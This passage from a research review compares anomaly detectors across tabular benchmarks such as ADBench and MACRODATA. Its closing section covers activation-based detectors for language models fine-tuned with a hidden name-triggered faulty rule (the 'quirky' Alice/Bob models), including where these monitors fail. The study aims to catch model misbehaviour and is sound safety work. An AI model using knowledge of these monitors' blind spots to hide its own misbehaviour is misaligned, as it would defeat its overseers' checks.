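Both versions' treatments of duplicates are defensible. A detector has to handle an attack that really does arrive thirty times, but copies created by a recording error should be removed. The choice helped determine which detector the abstract names as best, although EIF and k-th-neighbor kNN were statistically tied in both versions.

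### Why the studies seem to disagree

Han and colleagues report no winner, while both versions of the study by Bouman and colleagues report a detector that beats 14 others. Much of the disagreement is in the wording, because Bouman and colleagues also found no detector that beat all the rest. They tested for differences between pairs of detectors and found many, nearly all between a strong detector and a weak one. Their larger set of detectors also included more weak ones to beat, among them several neural networks with adversarial training, which they suspect failed to converge.

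Some differences between the benchmarks are real, however. CBLOF, which groups the data into clusters and scores points by their distance from the large ones, had the best AUROC of the unsupervised detectors in *ADBench* but the worst mean AUROC of all 33 detectors in the published Bouman study. The original method multiplies each distance by the size of the point's own cluster, which can give high scores to normal points in big clusters. Bouman and colleagues also tested an unweighted variant that omits this step, and got means of 0.515 for the original and 0.740 for the variant. Both teams used the PyOD software library, which defaults to the unweighted variant, so *ADBench* probably tested that variant under the name CBLOF.

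A detector's rank also depends on its settings. In one later comparison of about 30 detectors on the *ADBench* datasets, kNN had an average rank of 9.0 when k was 5, and 11.1 when its scores were averaged over several values of k. Using default settings favors detectors whose defaults happen to suit the benchmark, and averaging favors detectors that are insensitive to their settings.

The two teams also prepared and scored their data differently. Han and colleagues cut large datasets to 10,000 rows and duplicated rows in datasets with fewer than 1,000. Duplicates can affect nearest-neighbor methods, as they did in http. Han and colleagues scored rows that the detectors had not learned from, while Bouman and colleagues scored the same rows that the detectors had learned from.

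### Why nearest neighbors did well on ADBench

*ADBench* became the standard test for new detectors, and kNN, which dates from 2000, repeatedly ranked near the top. In 2024 Livernoche and colleagues introduced DTE, a family of detectors based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. They compared it with 23 other methods on the *ADBench* datasets, and one version, DTE-NP, ranked first, with kNN second. In 2025 Shen and colleagues introduced FoMo-0D, a neural network trained to detect anomalies using only artificial tables. Its performance did not differ significantly from kNN's.

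Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MACRODATA*, explain why three such different methods perform alike. DTE assumes that an anomaly is a normal point to which someone has added random noise, and scores a point by how much noise it seems to contain. Suppose that a point x is some normal point x₀ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of d features. If every normal point is equally likely to be x₀, the likelihood of a given noise level is proportional to

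σ⁻ᵈ × Σ exp(−‖x − x₀‖² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the normal points. The exponential shrinks so quickly with distance that the nearest normal point dominates the sum. If r is the distance to that point, what remains is σ⁻ᵈ exp(−r² / 2σ²), which is largest when σ² = r²/d. The most likely amount of noise therefore depends only on the distance to the nearest neighbor. For a better approximation, DTE-NP uses the average squared distance to the k nearest neighbors, so it ranks points exactly as one variant of kNN would.

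FoMo-0D reached a similar result by a different method. Its training tables contained artificial anomalies drawn from the same clusters as the normal points, but with inflated variances. Ding and colleagues conclude that the anomalies in *ADBench* probably resemble Gaussian noise and are mostly global, meaning they stand out in many features at once.

A calculation shows why that would favor kNN. If the data has 20 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two normal points averages 40, with a standard deviation of about 13. An anomaly that is off by 2 in every feature adds 80, which is easy to detect, while one that is off by 3 in a single feature adds only 9, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

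The conclusion is inferred from which detectors perform best, since nobody inspected the anomalies. Bouman and colleagues' results count somewhat against it. They used many of the same datasets, classed about a third of them as local, and found that kNN led on those too. kNN may succeed partly because it does reasonably well on both kinds of dataset.

An experiment in *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation some support. The researchers trained one neural detector only on artificial anomalies with inflated variance and another on a mixture of these and four other kinds. The first scored 0.920 on *ADBench* and the second 0.898, as one would expect if inflated-variance anomalies were the most relevant to that benchmark. However, the mixture was also harder to learn from. When the researchers controlled the order of the training tasks, the score with the mixture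 rose to 0.926.

*MACRODATA* makes other criticisms of *ADBench*. The benchmark contains near-duplicates, such as two versions of the same satellite images, which count twice in any average. Nearly half its datasets have fewer than 20 features. One dataset, on wines, has about 120 normal points and only 10 anomalies. At that size, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of almost 0.09 by a standard formula, which is more than the gap between most of the detectors in these studies.

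They also point out that many of the datasets cannot be used to distinguish between detectors. Most detectors score above 0.9 on a few easy datasets and near chance on a few hard ones. In the published Bouman study, for instance, all 33 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.65 on a dataset of speech recordings. The results tables therefore include some datasets where detectors do poorly together, as well as datasets where their ranking reverses.

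### A benchmark of 2,446 datasets

Ding and colleagues built a replacement in three parts. The first, OddBench, has 790 datasets whose labels name something that went wrong, such as fraud, a fault or an attack. The team searched half of TabLib, a collection of 627 million tables from GitHub and the web, for columns containing such words. They inspected 2,907 candidates by hand, kept the 1,300 that concerned anomalies, and removed duplicates to leave 790. The second part, OvRBench, has 856 classification datasets in which the largest class is treated as normal and rows from the other classes as anomalies. The third, SynBench, has 800 artificial datasets.

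In each dataset, the detectors train on half of the normal rows, then score the other half mixed with the anomalies. This is the trusted-data setting, whereas in *ADBench*'s original tests and the Bouman study, the training data also contained unlabeled anomalies.

The team compared 14 detectors, choosing most of them because they had ranked near the top in earlier studies. Three are pretrained networks, which the team calls foundation models. The newest, OutFormer, comes from *From Zero to Hero*. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and was trained on a stream of artificial tables with labeled anomalies. Given a new table's normal rows as context and the rows to score, it outputs scores without further training or choice of settings. Its assumption about q, the distribution of anomalies in the likelihood ratio, comes from the artificial anomalies.

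The main results use the area under the precision–recall curve instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. The area summarizes precision over all thresholds, so it depends more than AUROC on whether the highest scores belong to anomalies. The table shows eight of the detectors.

| Detector | Average rank out of 14 | Standard deviation of rank | Win rate | Elo rating |
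|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer (pretrained) | 4.84 | 3.8 | 0.69 | 1355 |
| EGMM | 4.88 | 3.6 | 0.68 | 1535 |
| TabPFN-OD (pretrained) | 5.22 | 4.0 | 0.66 | 1604 |
| DTE-NP | 6.12 | 2.9 | 0.59 | 1026 |
| LOF | 6.20 | 3.5 | 0.58 | 1265 |
| FoMo-0D (pretrained) | 6.20 | 4.0 | 0.59 | 1283 |
| kNN | 6.68 | 3.0 | 0.55 | 1036 |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 | 3.9 | 0.34 | 633 |

EGMM fits many Gaussian mixture models and averages their estimates of how likely each point is. One can think of it as extending Mahalanobis distance to data with several clusters. TabPFN-OD uses a pretrained network to predict each feature from the others and gives high anomaly scores to rows it predicts poorly.

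With this many datasets, the detectors are no longer tied, and paired tests put OutFormer significantly ahead of all 13 rivals. The authors conclude that pretrained detectors now dominate and that EGMM is the only older method still competitive with them. That conclusion fits OutFormer and TabPFN-OD better than FoMo-0D, which has the same average rank as LOF, a method from 2000.

### How much OutFormer's lead means

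Over 2,446 datasets, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. OutFormer leads EGMM by only 0.04 places, though its lead over kNN is a more substantial 1.84 places. By Elo rating, which updates after each win or loss, TabPFN-OD is first, EGMM second and OutFormer third.

OutFormer has a clear lead on average but still loses often. Its win rate of 0.69 means that it beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen dataset about 69% of the time. Its rank among the 14 detectors has a standard deviation of 3.8, close to the 4.0 expected if ranks were drawn at random for each dataset. It finishes near the top more often than the others, but it may finish almost anywhere on a given dataset. The rank of kNN varies less, and kNN finishes near the middle more consistently.

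The benchmark may also favor OutFormer. A third of the datasets come from SynBench, which generated them using the same three families of distributions and five kinds of anomaly that OutFormer was trained on. OutFormer's four developers are also among the five people who built the benchmark. The pooled ranking therefore partly measures how well OutFormer does on the kind of data it was trained on, though this does not make the results wrong.

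The detectors' results are closer on real data alone, measured by AUROC. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding and colleagues compared OutFormer with 11 other detectors on *ADBench*, this time letting all of them learn from normal data only. OutFormer had the best average rank, 4.02, followed by TabPFN-OD with 4.74, kNN with 5.05 and DTE-NP with 5.12. It beat kNN on 49% of the datasets, lost on 32% and tied on 19%. The p-values against its three closest rivals were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, all above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the paper describes OutFormer as significantly better than all the other methods on *ADBench*.

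All of these detectors may also miss many anomalies. On both OddBench and OvRBench, a random forest trained on labeled anomalies consistently outperformed OutFormer. The comparison favors the random forest, because the benchmarks include only datasets on which a random forest could reach an AUROC of at least 0.6. Still, the features in these tables often contain information about the anomalies that the best unsupervised score does not use.

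### Clean training data changes the order

Isolation forest outperformed LOF in the older studies but ranked below it in the newer ones. In the published Bouman study, whose data included unlabeled anomalies, isolation forest had a mean AUROC of 0.759 and LOF 0.617. In *From Zero to Hero*, where detectors learned only from normal rows, LOF had an average rank of 6.04 out of 12 on *ADBench*, ahead of isolation forest at 8.46. On the 2,446 datasets of *MACRODATA*, also with clean training data, the average ranks out of 14 were 6.20 for LOF and 9.56 for isolation forest.

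A likely reason is that similar anomalies make one another look normal when they are mixed into the data that LOF learns from, as the copied anomalies did in *ADBench*. Bouman and colleagues use this effect to explain why LOF did so well in tests by Campos and colleagues, whose datasets contained few anomalies. When the reference data are clean, LOF compares each new anomaly only with normal points, however many similar anomalies there are. Clean data help isolation forest less, because its random cuts depend less on a point's immediate neighbors.

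The studies differ in other ways, including their settings and datasets, so the training data may not explain the whole swap. But the swap is large, so the best-known advice from the older benchmarks, to start with an isolation forest, may not suit a user who has trusted data.

### How stable the rankings are

Klüttermann and colleagues measured the instability of rankings on the 690 datasets in the public part of OddBench, using seven fast detectors, including kNN, LOF and isolation forest. They calculated the standard deviation of each detector's rank across benchmark settings, then averaged the results over the detectors. For example, a detector with average ranks of 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 and 3.4 in four settings would contribute a standard deviation of 0.28. To separate the causes of instability, they varied each benchmark choice 100 times while holding the others fixed.

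The average ranks ran from 3.37 for kNN to 4.88 for CBLOF, with adjacent detectors typically 0.25 places apart. If two detectors' ranks vary independently, each with the study's average standard deviation of 0.34, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.48. Detectors 0.25 places apart would then swap order in about 30% of benchmarks, and the best and worst would swap in about one in a thousand.

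This fits the finding that five of the seven detectors often came first and the other two almost never did. Someone who wanted to promote any one of those five would have needed to try at most eight random settings before finding one in which it won.

Some of the instability is sampling error. If the ranks of seven detectors varied at random across datasets, their standard deviation would be 2, and an average over 100 datasets would have a standard error of about 0.2. Adding datasets reduces this error but not the instability that comes from hyperparameters, so the benefit levels off. Klüttermann and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the effect of hyperparameters, since neural networks have many more of them than the simple methods they tested. Pretrained detectors largely avoid this problem because they have no hyperparameters to tune.

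Papers continue to report new methods that rank first by small margins. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, Diop (2026) reports that the detector WAND has the best mean rank of 17 methods on 47 *ADBench* datasets. Diop describes WAND's AUROC as on par with that of the other 16 methods and recommends WAND because it can also identify the features that made a point look anomalous.

### The finding as it stands

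On tabular data, no detector is best on every dataset, but some now clearly outperform others on average. The order among the leading detectors is much less certain and can change with the metric, the hyperparameters or the treatment of duplicate rows. In the trusted-data setting, OutFormer currently has the best average, with EGMM and TabPFN-OD close behind, but simple methods such as kNN still win on a large minority of datasets.

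The newest results are weakest for data with many features. FoMo-0D accepts at most 100 features and picks 100 at random when there are more. TabPFN-OD also samples up to 100 features on large datasets, and *MACRODATA* limited EGMM to 200. DTE-NP significantly outperformed FoMo-0D across all 57 *ADBench* datasets (p = 0.016), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.164) without the datasets made from the internal features of image and text networks. The advantage of DTE-NP, which amounts to a form of kNN, therefore came partly from the datasets that most resemble a language model's activations.

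## Experiments with known anomaly types and with labels

Real datasets contain unknown mixtures of anomalies, so ranking detectors on them gives only indirect evidence of why one beats another. Researchers can test the cause directly by adding synthetic anomalies of one known type at a time to similar normal data and checking whether the ranking changes.

### Building four types of anomaly

Han and colleagues did this with 47 of the *ADBench* datasets. For each one they discarded the original anomalies, fitted a statistical model to the normal rows and generated new normal rows from it. They then altered the model in one of four ways to generate anomalies:

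- Local anomalies are unusual for their neighborhood. The model is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the normal data as several elliptical clusters. Multiplying each cluster's covariance matrix by 5 keeps its center in place but makes it about 2.2 times as wide.
- Global anomalies can fall anywhere in the space. They come from a uniform distribution over a box whose edges are the minimum and maximum of each feature, multiplied by 1.1.
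- Dependency anomalies have ordinary values in every feature but break the relationships between features. A vine copula models those relationships separately from the distribution of each feature. To make anomalies, the researchers remove the copula and draw each feature independently.
- Clustered anomalies resemble one another. Multiplying the mean of each cluster in the Gaussian mixture by 5 produces compact groups away from the normal data.

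Not all of these anomalies are detectable. If the normal data form one Gaussian cluster, Mahalanobis distance is the best possible score for local anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.83 for two features and 0.99 for ten. With two features, 37% of the local anomalies fall inside the ellipse that contains 90% of normal points.

Dependency anomalies can also look normal by chance. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A row with the values 1.5 and −1.5 is very unusual, although neither value is unusual on its own. But when the two values are drawn independently, about 46% of rows still fall in the diagonal band that holds 95% of normal rows.

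The recipe for clustered anomalies moves a cluster by an amount that depends on where zero happens to be. It moves a cluster with a mean of 10 by 40 units and does not move one centered on zero.

### Which detector wins on each type

LOF was statistically the best of the 14 unsupervised detectors on local anomalies, and kNN was statistically the best on global ones. kNN ranked first and LOF second on dependency anomalies. The one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the data, did best on clustered anomalies, where LOF did poorly.

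LOF probably did poorly because *ADBench* leaves unlabeled anomalies in the training data, where clustered anomalies make one another look normal. With trusted training data, LOF should easily find a distant cluster, so this reversal may not occur.

Dependency anomalies are hard to detect for a different group of detectors, those that score each feature separately. HBOS, which Goldstein and Uchida suggested when the kind of anomaly is unknown, is one of these. Dependency anomalies have the same distribution as normal data in every feature, so such a detector has almost no information for telling them apart.

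Han and colleagues adapted their method from *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020). In that paper, Steinbuss and Böhm built local, dependency and global anomalies from 19 real datasets. They tested LOF and a weighted form of kNN, each with 5 and 100 neighbors, along with isolation forest and a density estimate. LOF with 5 neighbors was the worst detector on global anomalies and the best on local and dependency anomalies. On dependency anomalies, LOF with 100 neighbors, weighted kNN with 100 neighbors and isolation forest all did little better than guessing.

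Changing k alone took LOF from first place to near failure on the same anomalies. The choice of k may also explain why kNN won on dependency anomalies in *ADBench*, where its default was 5 neighbors. For dependency anomalies, using a small neighborhood seems to matter more than whether the detector measures distance or relative density.

Steinbuss and Böhm generated the data themselves, so they knew the densities of normal points (p) and anomalies (q) and could also compute ideal scores. The likelihood ratio q/p did best, as theory requires, and p alone did worse. Among the detectors, the density estimate followed p most closely but was not the best at finding anomalies. LOF with 5 neighbors followed p less closely than the others, yet agreed with the likelihood ratio more than some of them did. This supports the earlier argument that a detector's success depends on its implicit assumption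 about q as well as on how well it models p.

### Training one network on different anomalies

The detectors in these experiments differ in many ways besides their assumptions about anomalies. An experiment in *From Zero to Hero* removes most of the other differences. Ding and colleagues trained a separate network with FoMo-0D's design on each of five families of artificial anomalies, then tested every network on all five.

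Two families use copulas to generate normal data. In one, the anomalies break the dependence between features, and in the other, some features move toward the ends of their ranges. Two more use artificial causal models, in which some variables determine others. Their anomalies come from broken or reversed causal links, or from extra noise that is added to a variable and spreads to others. The last family uses Gaussian mixtures and creates anomalies by inflating the variance of one cluster along some features.

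The table gives AUROCs, with the mean over the five families in the last column. The last two rows are for networks trained on all five families together.

| Detector | Copula, dependence | Copula, extremes | Causal, links | Causal, noise | Gaussian mixture | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on copula, dependence | 0.994 | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.816 |
| Trained on copula, extremes | 0.861 | 0.923 | 0.646 | 0.701 | 0.831 | 0.792 |
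| Trained on causal, links | 0.785 | 0.803 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.760 | 0.858 |
| Trained on causal, noise | 0.767 | 0.835 | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.753 | 0.863 |
| Trained on Gaussian mixture | 0.862 | 0.902 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.930 |
| kNN | 0.849 | 0.890 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.864 | 0.910 |
| Isolation forest | 0.677 | 0.776 | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.742 | 0.821 |
| Mixture, random order | 0.961 | 0.878 | 0.980 | 0.963 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
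| Mixture, with curriculum | 0.980 | 0.951 | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.930 | 0.963 |

The networks trained on a single anomaly family specialize in that family, and some rankings reverse by large margins from one family to another. The network trained on broken dependence beats the one trained on broken causal links by 0.21 on broken dependence but loses to it by 0.22 on broken causal links. However, the families differ in their normal data as well as in their anomalies, so the anomalies may not explain the whole gap.

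Comparing the two copula families avoids this problem because their normal data come from the same generator. Training on the wrong type of anomaly lowers performance by 0.13 in tests on broken dependence and by 0.11 in tests on extremes. Between the two causal families, the drop is at most 0.014. Two types of anomaly can therefore have quite different causes and still be nearly the same problem for a detector.

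The detectors also differ in how specialized they are. The network trained on Gaussian mixtures does well on all five families, and kNN has a higher mean than the other four specialists. kNN also beats isolation forest on every family, so changing the anomaly type does not reverse the ranking of every pair of detectors.

Training on a mixture removes most of the specialization, but only if the training goes well. When the families came in random order, the network scored 0.873 on Gaussian mixtures, far below the specialist's 0.941. Ding and colleagues found that the other families produced larger updates to the network, which kept it from learning Gaussian mixtures properly. Their curriculum divides the training data into 25 categories by family and number of features. It samples more from categories in which the network is confidently right about some points and confidently wrong about others,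 and for much of the training it ignores the points with the highest loss.

With the curriculum, the mixture network has a mean of 0.963, the same as choosing the best specialist for each family. It scores about 0.01 lower than those specialists on two families and 0.03 higher on copula extremes.

This holds for the families in the mixture. When the researchers trained the larger OutFormer network without the broken-dependence family, its mean AUROC over all five families fell from 0.971 to 0.949. Without Gaussian mixtures, it fell to 0.940. If the whole drop came from the missing family, the AUROC on that family fell by about 0.11 for broken dependence and 0.16 for Gaussian mixtures. Leaving out either causal family made no difference, presumably because the network learned enough from the other one. A detector trained on many anomaly types can therefore be nearly the best on all of them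 and still be weak on a type left out of its training.

### What labels add

Han and colleagues also tested 16 methods that use labels. They labeled between 1% and 100% of the anomalies in the training data and left all other rows unlabeled. In a training set with 350 anomalies, 1% is three or four examples.

Nine of the methods were ordinary supervised classifiers, which treat the unlabeled rows as normal. The other seven were semi-supervised, and most combine the labels with a model of the unlabeled data. DeepSAD, for instance, trains a network to map most of the data close to a central point and labeled anomalies far from it. The table gives median AUROCs on the real datasets.

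| Anomalies labeled | Semi-supervised | Fully supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.756 | 0.608 |
| 5% | 0.810 | 0.727 |

With 1% of the anomalies labeled, most semi-supervised methods beat CBLOF, the best unsupervised detector on these datasets. Most fully supervised methods needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to beat it. Labels also helped the fully supervised methods ignore irrelevant features. When the researchers added half as many noise features as there were original features, none of these methods lost more than 5% of its AUROC, while unsupervised and semi-supervised methods lost up to 10%. When 5% of the rows were mislabeled, the methods that use labels lost only about 2%.

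The injected anomalies gave nearly the opposite result. On the local, global and dependency types, most methods with labels did worse than the best unsupervised detector for that type. On local anomalies, every method with labels except XGBOD did worse than LOF, however many labels it had. XGBOD, which gives a classifier the scores of several unsupervised detectors as extra features, did worse than LOF until more than half of the training anomalies had labels. Methods with labels, especially the semi-supervised ones, outperformed the best unsupervised detector only on clustered anomalies.

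Han and colleagues suggest that a few labeled examples can represent clustered anomalies, which are alike, but not local anomalies, which differ from one another. The geometry supports this explanation, because local anomalies surround their cluster on all sides, and an example on one side is little help in finding those on another. If there is only one cluster, a linear classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 however many labels it gets, because the anomalies and the normal points have the same center. A compact group of anomalies lies in a particular direction from the normal data, and a handful of examples is enough to find that direction.

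The results on real and injected anomalies are compatible because they compare labels with different baselines. On real data, the baseline was the unsupervised detector with the best average over all datasets, while on injected data it was the best detector for the anomaly type, which a user could choose only by knowing the type. Real anomalies may also be more clustered than the injected local ones, since many of the real datasets use a whole class, such as one handwritten digit, as the anomalies.

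In the injected tests, the labeled anomalies and the test anomalies were generated the same way, so the experiments do not test whether labels help detect new kinds of anomaly.

### What injected anomalies can and cannot show

Experiments that inject anomalies into data provide the best evidence that anomaly types cause rank reversals. They change only the anomalies and keep the normal data and detectors the same, so any change in the ranking must come from the anomalies. Comparisons between real datasets cannot isolate the cause because the datasets also differ in size, features and much else.

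But the recipes closely match the detectors' assumptions, so each detector unsurprisingly wins on its own type. The global recipe uses the uniform distribution that kNN implicitly assumes, and the local one makes a blurred copy of the normal data, which suits LOF. Steinbuss and Böhm acknowledge this bias and suggest leaving out any detector that uses the same statistical model as the generator. They also point out that features can depend on one another in infinitely many wrong ways, so the number of possible anomaly types is infinite.

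Papers also do not always use the names of the types consistently. *ADBench* makes local anomalies by inflating the variance of Gaussian clusters. FoMo-0D learned from anomalies made in much the same way, yet Ding and colleagues, in *MACRODATA*, take its success as a sign that real anomalies in *ADBench* are mostly global. If the clusters are equally wide, the anomalies drawn from the inflated clusters are the outermost points, and kNN finds them. Detecting them requires a local method only when the clusters differ in width, as in Breunig and colleagues' example.

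These experiments also don't show how common each type is in practice. Steinbuss and Böhm found that detectors ranked similarly on real anomalies and on uniform ones, but a uniform distribution fit the real anomalies worse than a Gaussian mixture or a vine copula did. So a ranking on global anomalies may predict the ranking on real tables even though the real anomalies are not uniform.

Most of this evidence also comes from data with few features, whereas a single layer of a language model typically has thousands. Han and colleagues left the image and text datasets, which have 512 or 768 features, out of the tests of anomaly types, partly because fitting vine copulas to that many features takes a lot of computation. Steinbuss and Böhm dropped tables with 53 and 166 features to save computing time.

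## Detectors trained only on normal activations

Researchers have tested standard detectors on text embeddings, each of which summarizes a whole text as one vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Some of these embeddings come from a language model's hidden layers, so they resemble activations. However, the anomalies in these tests are texts with an unusual topic or tone, not cases of the model misbehaving.

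### Standard detectors on text embeddings

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested eight detectors on eight collections of text. It used 768-dimensional embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model, and 3,072-dimensional embeddings from OpenAI. It treated one class in each collection, such as spam or world news, as anomalous and fitted the detectors only to normal texts.

Replacing BERT with the OpenAI embedding raised the average AUROC across all detectors and collections from 0.59 to 0.66. Replacing the weakest detector with the strongest raised AUROC from 0.46 to 0.78. The detector mattered more, but mainly because some detectors were very weak. The two strongest were LOF and LUNAR, a neural network that scores points using their nearest neighbors. They differed by less than 0.05 on either embedding, and each gained at least 0.13 when the OpenAI embedding replaced BERT.

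In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared ten detectors on 33 embeddings of 12 datasets, again fitting them to normal texts. The average AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across detectors, from 0.61 to 0.81 across embeddings, and from 0.50 to 0.90 across datasets, so performance varied more with the dataset than with the detector or embedding.

The three best detectors on average were an autoencoder (0.789), LOF (0.783) and kNN (0.777). An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs data, and it scores each point by its reconstruction error. The rankings reverse between datasets, but the differences are modest. The autoencoder scores 0.07 higher than LOF on news articles and 0.06 lower on scientific abstracts.

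On the hardest dataset, which uses positive movie reviews as normal data and negative ones as anomalies, no detector averages above 0.57. Embeddings group reviews by many things besides sentiment, so a negative review may lie close to positive ones. Language models can still recognize the difference when asked directly. On a second set of movie reviews, Xiao and Fan showed two language models some positive examples and asked them to rate new reviews for abnormality. The models scored 0.81 and 0.82, while kNN and an autoencoder scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on embeddings from related models. Over all 12 datasets, though, asking the models directly did much worse than using embeddings.

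### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues ran the closest direct test on activations. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sets of questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and other topics. Each prompt contained a character's name. The models, which researchers call quirky, learned to answer correctly for 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule for 16 "Bob-like" names.

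The trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test data came from the hardest quarter and used the other twelve names of each kind. A good detector scores the Bob prompts higher than the Alice prompts, even though the hard Alice prompts are also unfamiliar. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so checking the answer is not enough to catch the faulty reasoning.

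Besides activations in the residual stream, the researchers tried several other kinds of features:

- Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if one replaced part of its activations, for example with their average. It describes which parts of the network influenced the answer. A variant, called probe shift, measures the effect on a probe that predicts the model's answer.
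- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One score, L₀, counts the features that are active on a test input but were never active on trusted data.
- A normalizing flow is a reversible network that transforms activations into a simpler distribution, in which distances may be more informative.

They scored most of these features with Mahalanobis distance or LOF. On Mistral, the six detectors that used activations, attribution or probe shift had mean AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.85. A detector that measured how much rephrasing a question changed the answer averaged 0.51, and a probe trained to recognize common misconceptions averaged 0.64. On Llama, the means ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, with LOF on activations highest and Mahalanobis distance on activations second.

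Three of Llama's ten tasks should not count toward those averages. Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on them, so there was no anomalous behavior to detect. Without those tasks, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 and LOF 0.843, which reverses their order.

### Spread between tasks and between detectors

The table shows eight detectors on five tasks that Llama did learn. Each score combines the detector's results over all the layers it used.

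| Features and score | Addition | Modular addition | Multiplication | Population | Sentiment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe shift, LOF | 0.996 | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.484 | 0.741 | 0.818 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.541 | 0.799 |
| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.475 | 0.553 | 0.798 |
| Activations, LOF | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.581 | 0.488 | 0.798 |
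| Attribution, LOF | 0.982 | 0.912 | 0.896 | 0.479 | 0.659 | 0.786 |
| SAE, L₀ | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.481 | 0.454 | 0.784 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.918 | 0.762 | 0.663 | 0.498 | 0.322 | 0.633 |
| Normalizing flow, density | 0.489 | 0.497 | 0.882 | 0.472 | 0.565 | 0.581 |

The mean scores of the first six detectors differ by at most 0.034. The average score of those six falls from 0.996 on addition to 0.499 on population, a drop almost 15 times as large as that difference. The choice of detector matters, because the last two are clearly worse, but the first six perform about equally well on average.

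Choosing the best of the eight detectors for each task would raise the mean from 0.818 to 0.864, but the population task would still be close to guessing, at 0.58. This suggests that the detectors mostly fail on the same tasks, although the evidence is limited. Five of the seven tasks Llama learned are arithmetic. The detectors succeed on those five and struggle on the other two, so the results are closer to three independent observations than seven.

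Sentiment is the only task in the table where the choice of features makes a large difference. Probe shift beats the SAE score by 0.29 on sentiment but loses to it by 0.07 on multiplication. The reversal is clearer in Mistral's results, which the next table gives for the eight tasks that Mistral learned and on which the researchers tried all four detectors. The arithmetic column averages addition, subtraction and multiplication. The inference task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

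| Features and score | Arithmetic | Population | Hemisphere | Inference | Science | Sentiment | Mean of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, LOF | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.846 | 0.513 | 0.619 | 0.658 | 0.827 |
| Attribution, LOF | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.642 | 0.432 | 0.831 |
| Probe shift, LOF | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.941 | 0.887 | 0.457 | 0.409 | 0.822 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 | 0.637 | 0.975 | 0.928 |

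LOF on attribution features beats LOF on activations by 0.44 on inference and loses by 0.23 on sentiment, yet their mean scores are nearly equal. The scoring rule is the same, so the reversal comes from the features. It does not carry over to Llama, where attribution features did better than activations on sentiment. A user therefore could not have chosen the better features from the task alone.

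The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of features. On Llama's sentiment task, Mahalanobis distance on attribution features scores 0.322 when it combines all layers and 0.809 at layer 31 alone. Choosing layer 31 requires labeled anomalies, and picking the best of many layers after seeing their scores exaggerates how well the method would work on new data.

The quantum entropy detector in the last row has an advantage over the others because it also learns from the unlabeled test data. It rescales the data so that trusted activations vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test data vary more. Its score combines the overall distance from the trusted mean with the distance along the strongest of those directions. It also had the best average on Llama's seven learned tasks, 0.904. It comes closest to being the best single detector in the study, but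 using it requires collecting a batch of suspicious inputs before scoring them. If Bob prompts were rare in the batch, they would add little extra variation and the advantage would probably shrink.

### What the correlations compare

Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and the SAE's L₀ score, which is higher than the 0.97 between Mahalanobis distance and LOF cited earlier as a sign of shared failure. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on attribution features was only 0.60.

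In each of these figures, a data point is one dataset at one layer, with one detector's AUROC on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The correlation shows whether the two detectors succeed on the same tasks, but not whether they flag the same prompts, since both could have an AUROC of 0.80 on a task and make different mistakes. To compare their mistakes, one would have to correlate their scores on individual prompts.

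A large gap between easy and hard tasks also raises such correlations. On Llama's seven learned tasks, the combined-layer AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF have a correlation of 0.96, almost entirely because both detectors do well on arithmetic and badly elsewhere. On the five arithmetic tasks alone, the correlation is −0.4, although the scores there are all above 0.9 and so differ little.

The lower correlation of 0.60 suggests that attribution features contain some separate information. At several layers, detectors based on activations did no better than guessing, while those based on attribution did modestly better. The opposite was much less common. But simply joining the two kinds of features did not improve the results.

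### Names, labels and weak quirks

Three features of the experiment make it hard to know what the detectors responded to. In an earlier version of these datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. After Johnston and colleagues introduced the 32 names, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Mistral fell or stayed level on every task except modular addition, and on many it fell a lot. Some of the earlier success had therefore come from the names.

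The new names may not have removed the problem. Mistral did not properly learn the quirk for modular addition, so it behaved much the same for both characters. LOF on its activations still separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts with an AUROC of 0.999, so a detector can score almost perfectly on this benchmark even when the model barely misbehaves. Fine-tuning had presumably taught the model to represent the two groups of names differently but not to act on the difference.

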